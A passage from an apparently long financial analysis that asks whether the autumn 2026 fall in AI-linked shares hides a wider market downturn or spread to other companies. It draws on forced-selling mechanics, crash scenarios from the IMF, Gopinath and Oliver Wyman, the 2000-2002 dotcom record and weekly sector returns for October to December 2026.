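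Ordinary savers are also becoming more exposed. Georgieva reports that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Pension funds that buy a broad mix of safe bonds therefore own more AI debt than before. These companies are among the borrowers least likely to default, but their bonds could still lose value.

### Funds sell other shares

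A fund can pass on its losses even if it never defaults. Suppose it has $100 of investors' money and $100 of loans, and puts half into AI shares and half into shares of other companies. If the AI shares fall 30%, the fund has $170 of shares, of which $70 is investors' money. To get back to $2 of shares for every $1 of investors' money, it has to sell $30 of shares. It may sell shares of the other companies because their prices have held up.

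Index funds spread selling from AI shares to other shares, even when investors haven't borrowed money. When a frightened saver takes $100 out of an S&P 500 fund, the fund sells some of its shares in every company, including about $51 of shares outside AI.

Vamvakidis and Wu report that investors have been borrowing to buy AI shares, and rising margin debt suggests the same. Outsiders can't easily estimate how much forced selling this borrowing could cause, because they rarely know when a fund's lenders can demand their money. Losses that spread through forced selling are also the easiest to reverse, because the selling makes a sound company's shares cheaper without reducing its profits, which gives investors with cash a good reason to buy them.

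Companies that need investors' money to survive are more vulnerable. Edwards reported in November 2025 that 806 companies in the Russell 2000, about 40% of the index, had no profits. Most were technology companies that had benefited from optimism about AI.

### What could soften the blow

Investors who give up on AI can buy other shares, as many did in the autumn of 2026. If AI-linked shares fell 30% and the rest of the market rose 10%, the S&P 500 would lose about 9.5%, compared with 14.6% if the rest of the market stayed flat. Households would lose about $2 trillion less on $40 trillion of shares.

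Lower bond yields would help too. Nervous investors often move into government bonds, which raises bond prices and lowers yields. By the simple growth formula, if investors' required return had been half a percentage point lower in early November, the S&P 500 would have been worth about 10% more. Cheaper mortgages would also help the homebuilders that suffered when yields rose.

But investors might not turn to American bonds for safety this time. GlobalCapital's *US and world economy at risk from AI bust* warns that there is no guarantee that government bonds or the dollar would rise as they did in 2008. Rising yields could even start the crash. Vamvakidis and Wu list a sharper rise in yields among the main dangers to markets. Bonds would then fall along with shares from the start, so they would not offset losses on shares as they usually do.

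The Federal Reserve could cut interest rates to encourage borrowing, but inflation limits by how much. Kurtenbach reports that the IMF forecasts global inflation of 4.7% in 2026 and 4.1% in 2027. The IMF assumes that oil will average $96 a barrel in 2026, nearly 41% more than in 2025, and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March.

An AI crash would reduce inflation somewhat because people and companies would spend less, but it wouldn't reopen the strait. If inflation stayed high, the Federal Reserve might merely cancel a planned interest rate increase, which would help less than a cut. This matters for Furman's mild result because the central bank in his model responds to both output and inflation. The government could spend more instead, but The Indicator from Planet Money notes that it has less room to do so than after the dotcom crash because its debt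 is about 120% of output.

### How bad do the published scenarios get?

Gopinath (2025), in *Gita Gopinath on the crash that could torch $35trn of wealth*, called the world "dangerously dependent on American stocks". If the dotcom crash happened again, American households would lose more than $20 trillion, or about 70% of a year's US output, and foreign investors more than $15 trillion, or about 20% of the rest of the world's output, according to INDmoney's *Gita Gopinath’s Big Warning*. Relative to output, the foreign losses would be twice as large as in the dotcom crash, Gopinath wrote in a post quoted by Finviz.

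Oliver Wyman makes almost the same assumption and gets a total of about $33 trillion. Its equity-only case ends in a significant recession. Its other case adds a wave of defaults on AI debt, which would worsen the recession, but the consultancy gives no separate figure for the damage.

An IMF scenario from October 2025 combined a moderate fall in AI shares with tighter credit, and lowered global growth by 0.4 percentage points (IMF, 2026). A year later the IMF considered a much worse outcome, in which AI or its profits fall far short of expectations, but didn't say how likely this was. 凤凰网 reports that it would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, with less investment in the United States, fewer exports from Asia and a weaker dollar.

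| Scenario | Assumption | Result | Why the rest of the market falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, 2026 | AI building and share gains reverse | US growth down about 0.5 points, then 0.25 | Hit by lower spending, if it falls at all |
| IMF, 2025 | Moderate fall in AI shares, tighter credit | Global growth down 0.4 points | Hit by tighter credit |
| IMF, 2026 | AI disappoints and investors lose confidence | Global growth down by up to 1.3 points in 2028 | Hit by lower investment, trade and confidence |
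| Bank of England, 2025 | Sharp market correction | "Material impact" on the UK, without a figure | Hit by trouble in world markets |
| Gopinath, 2025 | Repeat of the dotcom crash | $35 trillion lost, US growth near zero | Falls by assumption; lower spending then hits companies |
| Oliver Wyman, equity only | Repeat of the dotcom crash | $33 trillion lost, recession | Hit as the fall in AI shares spreads |
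| Oliver Wyman, with debt | AI borrowers also default | A worse recession, without a separate figure | Hit by lenders' losses as well |

In each of these scenarios, losses in AI shares could spread to companies outside AI even if those companies were healthy beforehand. The scenarios therefore can't support the claim that AI is hiding an existing downturn.

The two largest estimates also start by assuming a lot of contagion. The Nasdaq fell by almost 80% in the dotcom crash and the S&P 500 by about half. If today's AI-linked shares fell 80% and the rest of the market held steady, the S&P 500 would lose about 39%. For the index to lose half its value, the rest of the market would also have to fall by more than 20%, entering a bear market even though those companies' profits are still growing.

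A repeat of the crash that began in March 2000 is also less likely because shares are much cheaper relative to expected profits than they were then. If the S&P 500 halved from its early December level, it would trade at about 8.5 times expected profits, so a fall that deep would be plausible only if profits collapsed too.

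## What other shares did when technology shares fell

Forecasts of an AI crash usually include a fall in other shares. At least twice in the past three decades, from March 2000 and from October 2026, technology shares fell steeply while most other shares held up at first. If only AI companies are in trouble, other shares should change little. If AI shares have been hiding a wider downturn, other shares should already be weak. If losses spread from AI shares to the rest of the market, other shares should fall after AI shares do.

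### From 2000 to 2002, other shares rose before they fell

The Nasdaq index reached its dotcom peak on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 51% by the end of that year. Most other kinds of shares rose. The table shows yearly returns, including dividends, from the index providers S&P and Russell. Value shares are shares with low prices relative to the company's profits or assets.

| | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | All three years |
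|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 technology sector | −40.9% | −25.9% | −37.4% | −72.6% |
| S&P 500 | −9.1% | −11.9% | −22.1% | −37.6% |
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 | +9.6% | −0.4% | −18.2% | −10.6% |
| Large value shares (Russell 1000 Value) | +7.0% | −5.6% | −15.5% | −14.7% |
| Small value shares (Russell 2000 Value) | +22.8% | +14.0% | −11.4% | +24.0% |

The figures for 2000 include about ten weeks before the peak, but this makes little difference for large value shares, which gained 0.5% in the first quarter and 6.5% in the rest of the year. They lost 27% between the end of 2000 and the end of September 2002, shortly before the market's low on 9 October. Someone who switched from technology to large value shares at the end of March 2000 would have roughly broken even by the end of 2001 and been down 22% by the end of September 2002.

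Many shares outside technology were weak before the market peaked in 2000, but this did not mean that a downturn was already under way. The New York Stock Exchange's advance-decline line, which tracks how many shares rise and how many fall, peaked in April 1998 and dropped for most of the next two years, while the S&P 500 kept setting records. Many of the neglected shares then rose once technology shares fell in 2000. Market breadth was also poor in September 2026.

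A recession began in March 2001, a year after the Nasdaq's peak, and ended that November, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions. Companies that had bought too many computers and too much telecoms equipment stopped ordering more, and operating profits at S&P 500 companies fell by almost a third that year. Even so, the equal-weighted index ended 2001 about where it had started. Its big loss came in 2002, after the recession had ended.

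In 2000, internet companies were closing while most others did fine, which fits the firm-failure concern well. The next two years look more like contagion, but other shocks make it hard to be sure. The attacks of 11 September 2001 hurt airlines and insurers, and accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom made investors doubt other companies' profits. WorldCom had expanded during the boom and went bankrupt in July 2002, so some of that damage was a late result of the boom.

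Falling interest rates also helped other shares in 2000 and 2001, and may not do so this time. Ten-year government bond yields fell from about 6% in March 2000 to about 5% by the end of the year. In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75%. In December 2026 investors expected it to raise rates.

### In October 2026, most shares rose while AI shares fell

The largest AI and chip companies lost about $5 trillion of market value between the S&P 500's record on 6 October and the end of the month, according to 金融界's *美股AI股十月蒸发5万亿美元 中期选举后“黄金窗口期”能否重现？* (2026). Nvidia and Alphabet lost about $835 billion each. Meanwhile, 625 other large American companies together gained about $1.3 trillion.

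The other companies gained only about a quarter of the $5 trillion in market value that the AI companies lost. Commentators described this as money moving out of AI and into everything else, but prices can fall with very little trading, so most of the lost value was not transferred to other investments.

The S&P 500 lost less than 1% in October, according to EconoTimes' *CNA Says S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Fell 6.8% in October* (2026), but nine of its 11 sectors and more than 70% of its shares gained. Technology made up about 41% of the index at the start of the month and fell 6.8%, so the rest of the index must have gained a little over 3%. The equal-weighted index, which tracks the average share, rose 4.4% in the four weeks to 30 October, while the standard index fell 1.1%, according to the trading company IG.

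A social media post by The Kobeissi Letter, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026), put the equal-weighted index 5.7 percentage points ahead for the month. That is close to IG's figure of 5.5 points, which covers slightly different dates. According to the post, AI shares fell more than 13% and the S&P 500 without AI gained 8%, far more than the 3% gain for shares outside technology.

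Much of that gap probably comes from differences in which companies are counted as technology or AI. The official technology sector leaves out Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla, so Alphabet's large loss lowers the return of "everything except technology" but not of "everything except AI". The post's two numbers may also be based on different lists of AI companies. They fit an index loss of about 0.9% only if AI-linked shares made up about 42% of the index, but Goldman Sachs's list puts them at 45% and Bianco's at 49%.

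Goldman Sachs' version of the index without AI shares is a more reliable guide. 第一财经 reported that this version had gained 12.4% in 2026 by 22 October, just ahead of the full index's 12%. It had trailed the full index for most of the year, then caught up within weeks. Funds that hold consumer staples, health-care and utility shares rose 7% to 10% in October.

All this is evidence against a hidden downturn. AI shares were pulling the index down, while most of the shares whose weakness they had supposedly hidden went up. The equal-weighted index was about 6% below its record at the start of October and about 2% below it at the end. The "correction" outside technology that Scott Brown had described on 2 October was mostly over by the end of the month. Jonathan Krinsky had said that either the laggards would catch up or the leaders would come down, and both happened.

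The fall in October best fits the concern about AI companies failing. Meta's shares fell 7% in one day after it announced more capital expenditure and plans to issue shares, and investors were worried about how much debt and equity CoreWeave and Oracle were selling. Shares in suppliers of power and equipment, such as Vistra and GE Vernova, also fell. But none of these companies had failed. Investors had become less confident that the spending would pay off. Even after falling 17% in October, a large fund of chip shares was up more than 50% for the year.

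### November: one week in which nearly everything fell

*Beneath the Index* (Der Stieg, 2026), a weekly newsletter, separates technology from the rest of the S&P 500. Its equal-weighted returns are its own calculations and may differ slightly from those of the official index.

| Week ending | S&P 500 | Technology sector | S&P 500 without technology | Equal-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | −2.7% | −6.7% | −0.1% | −1.1% |
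| 13 November | +2.5% | +2.1% | +2.9% | +2.6% |
| 20 November | −8.6% | −12.2% | −6.6% | −6.6% |
| 27 November | +5.6% | +7.7% | +4.7% | +5.4% |
| **All four weeks** | **−3.7%** | **−10.0%** | **+0.5%** | **−0.1%** |
| 4 December | 0.0% | −1.2% | +0.7% | +0.8% |

Over the four weeks to 27 November, technology shares lost a tenth of their value, while the rest of the market was almost unchanged. With one trading day left in the month, the S&P 500 was heading for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), although the average share had barely fallen.

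Despite that flat result, all 11 sectors fell in the week to 20 November, Der Stieg found. Technology's weight can't explain the wider fall, because technology makes up only about 15% of the equal-weighted index, compared with 34% of the standard one, according to *Equal weight S&P 500 ETFs playing defence* (Thackray, 2026). If the technology companies in the equal-weighted index fell 12.2% on average, the other companies must have fallen about 5.6%. That is a serious loss for a single week, and the best evidence of contagion that autumn.

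*Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on Friday 20 November and entered a correction. AMD, Micron and Nvidia each lost more than 13% that day, but most shares outside technology rose. The cereal maker General Mills gained 3.7% and the homebuilder Lennar gained 1%.

Most of the other companies' losses must therefore have come between Monday and Thursday, when the S&P 500 lost 5.1%. Their shares fell before the worst day for AI shares and steadied that day. If the losses had spread from AI shares, the other shares would more likely have fallen on or after that day. However, AI shares had already been falling for six weeks, and some funds may have been selling other shares to cover losses from October.

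Interest rates could explain part of the fall. On Wednesday the Federal Reserve published minutes of its last meeting, which showed that officials expected to raise rates further. By Thursday the ten-year government bond yield was 5.04%, up from 4.86% on 5 November. If investors' required return on shares rose by the same 0.18 percentage points, the S&P 500 would fall by about 3% under the simple growth formula. That is about half of the 5.6% that the other companies lost.

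A weaker explanation, suggested by some analysts, is that investors sold other shares to pay for Anthropic's share sale on Thursday. The sale raised $81.3 billion. Even if each dollar withdrawn from other shares lowered their total value by $5, the loss would be about $400 billion, or 0.7% of a market worth roughly $60 trillion.

Forced selling is more plausible. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley, told Reuters that "so much fast money has delevered out of tech", meaning that short-term investors had sold technology shares to reduce their borrowing. A fund reducing its borrowing may also sell shares in sound companies. But Slimmon was talking about technology, so his comment doesn't show how much these investors sold in other sectors.

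The rebound fits this explanation, because losses from forced selling are the easiest to reverse. The next week, the S&P 500 had its largest weekly gain in more than a year (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week*). Der Stieg reported gains in every sector, and the equal-weighted index recovered most of its loss. If investors had learned that most companies were in trouble, prices would have been less likely to recover so quickly.

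At the end of its worst week, the equal-weighted index was about 7% below its record, so by that measure the average share never entered a correction. By 4 December it was about 1% below its record, while the standard index was still at least 5% below its own.

Michael Antonelli, a market strategist at Baird, said on 20 November that investors were giving up the idea that AI companies could "spend unlimited amounts of money and support the stock market". But he didn't think the wider bull market was over.

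Carlson (2026) pointed out in *A Strange Year in the Stock Market* that by 17 November 2026, value shares were also far ahead of growth shares for the year, and the Magnificent Seven were trailing the rest of the S&P 500.

### On 4 December the index fell although most shares rose

The S&P 500 lost 1.47% on 4 December. The Associated Press reported in *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) that, with an hour of trading left, more of the index's shares were up than down. The technology sector fell more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua. It makes up a little over a third of the index, so it accounts for about 1.4 percentage points of the loss, and the rest of the market was roughly flat.

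AI shares fell on news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled and that Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for its quarterly report. CoreWeave was down 12% before the close, and Oracle dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. In Tokyo, shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss during the day. This was the clearest example so far of investors worrying about AI companies' revenue without selling most other shares.

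The autumn's best evidence for a hidden downturn came the same day, with news that American employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November. Economists had expected a gain of around 85,000 to 90,000. Unemployment fell to 4%, but James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, put this down more to people leaving the workforce than to new jobs.

One weak month of hiring isn't a trend, especially after employers added 144,000 jobs in October. Consumer sentiment was improving, the grocer Kroger and the beauty retailer Ulta both reported higher profits than analysts had expected, and the government had just raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth. Still, if companies outside AI were starting to struggle, they might well stop hiring before their profits fell.

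The weak jobs report made investors think the Federal Reserve was less likely to keep raising interest rates through 2027, so bond yields fell and homebuilders' shares rose. Share prices are a poor test of the economy on such a day, because bad news about jobs can push some shares up.

### How much of the fall was about AI?

Reporters explain a day's trading by matching price changes to the news, but they usually can't test whether the news caused the changes. The weekly figures make some explanations more likely than others.

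#### Nvidia's own troubles

Nvidia accounted for about two thirds of the S&P 500's net fall between 30 October and 4 December. The index lost 283 points, and Nvidia's weekly contributions in Der Stieg's newsletters add up to a loss of 192 points.

Some of Nvidia's problems were specific to the company. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November and returned on 23 November after the US government intervened. In early December, Congress questioned him about advanced Nvidia chips that had reached China despite American export curbs. An investor could sell Nvidia shares because of this scandal and still expect AI to be very profitable.

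In the week of Huang's resignation, investors seem to have moved money from Nvidia to its competitors. Nvidia lost 12.8%, while Broadcom and AMD each gained more than 18%, according to Der Stieg. CoreWeave had also given an encouraging forecast of demand for AI computing. But a week later Broadcom and AMD fell steeply along with Nvidia, which the scandal alone can't explain.

#### Interest rates

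Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, blamed rising interest rates around the world. 金融界 reported that he counted 42 increases by central banks in six months and thought investors would stay cautious until the increases ended. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged on 28 October, but two officials voted for an increase. By 4 December, futures prices implied a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates the following week.

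In 2022, when rates rose quickly, the equal-weighted index did about 7 percentage points better than the standard one, according to S&P Global. This was partly because it gives more weight to smaller and cheaper shares. It still lost about 11% that year. Rising rates therefore tend to hurt expensive technology shares most and other shares somewhat less.

The week to 20 November looks like a wider downturn, but October doesn't, because most other shares rose. November as a whole doesn't either. Property companies borrow heavily, so higher interest rates should hurt them, yet the S&P 500's real estate sector gained 1.06% that month, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Real Estate Index Sector Gains 1.06% in November* (2026).

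#### Oil

Energy shares gained about 10% in October and then lost 12% in the week to 6 November, when oil prices fell. Brent crude had swung between about $72 and $114 a barrel since the war with Iran began in February.

Those swings make the rest of the market look stronger in October and weaker in early November. In the week to 6 November, the S&P 500 without technology fell 0.1%, but without technology and energy it rose about 0.7%. Cheaper oil can help companies whose customers drive to their shops, so a drop in energy shares isn't necessarily bad news for other businesses.

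#### The midterm elections

Shares rose on 4 November, the day after the elections, partly because the uncertainty was over, but the relief lasted one day. Later reports gave the elections as a reason for AI shares to fall. Troise and Veiga pointed to winning candidates who wanted to slow data centre construction, and Reuters cited fears that the victorious Democrats would regulate AI more strictly.

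These explanations are compatible, because investors could be glad to have a result and then worry about what it meant for data centres. New limits on construction would mostly hurt AI companies and their suppliers, so this part of the election news counts as a reason for doubt about AI. So does President Trump's threat, in the week to 20 November, to penalize American companies that build data centres abroad.

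#### What is left for AI

Several causes overlapped, but doubts about AI best explain which shares fell most. Interest rates and oil affected shares in many industries, while chipmakers, cloud companies and data-centre suppliers repeatedly had the heaviest losses.

Gains in some technology shares can hide losses in others. In the week to 4 December, the technology sector fell only 1.2%, although Microsoft lost 8.7% and Nvidia 7.8%, Der Stieg reported. Warnings about the security of encryption had lifted shares in the cybersecurity companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike by more than 20%. A group of AI companies that excluded those two would have shown a larger loss.

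### Why two months can't settle it

By 23 May 2000, less than eleven weeks after its peak, the Nasdaq had lost 37%. It then rose 35% by the middle of July. The recession didn't start until about eight months later, and the average share's large losses didn't come for nearly two years, so an observer that summer could reasonably have said that the fall hadn't spread and that the worst might be over.

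On the same timetable, a recession would begin in October 2027, and most of the damage to other shares would come between late 2028 and the spring of 2029. There is no reason to expect an exact repeat, but the calm outside technology in 2000 did eventually end, after lasting far longer than the two months that had passed by December 2026.

Past patterns in share prices aren't very reassuring either. Jeff Hirsch, editor of the *Stock Trader's Almanac*, bought chip shares on 30 October. The S&P 500 had risen between the end of October and the following June in each of the 19 midterm election years since 1950. Hirsch said he would change his mind if the index fell below about 7,550, and a week later it closed at 7,377. The pattern could still hold, since June 2027 was months away, but an investor who relied on it in October would have been in a correction within three weeks.

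Profit reports will also take time to show any effects. The strong third-quarter profits outside the Magnificent Seven were earned before AI shares fell, so they can't show whether the fall has hurt any business. A company that lost a data-centre order in November would report the effect in 2027 at the earliest, and a shop whose customers felt poorer might take longer to notice.

The most important difference from 2001 is that AI companies are still buying equipment. The recession that year came after companies cut their orders for computers and telecoms gear. At the end of October 2026, Amazon still expected to spend about $220 billion on long-lived assets that year, and the big cloud companies planned to spend more in 2027. Builders and equipment makers were still getting paid when AI shares fell. No one will know how well other companies can cope without the cloud companies' orders until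 those spending plans are cut.
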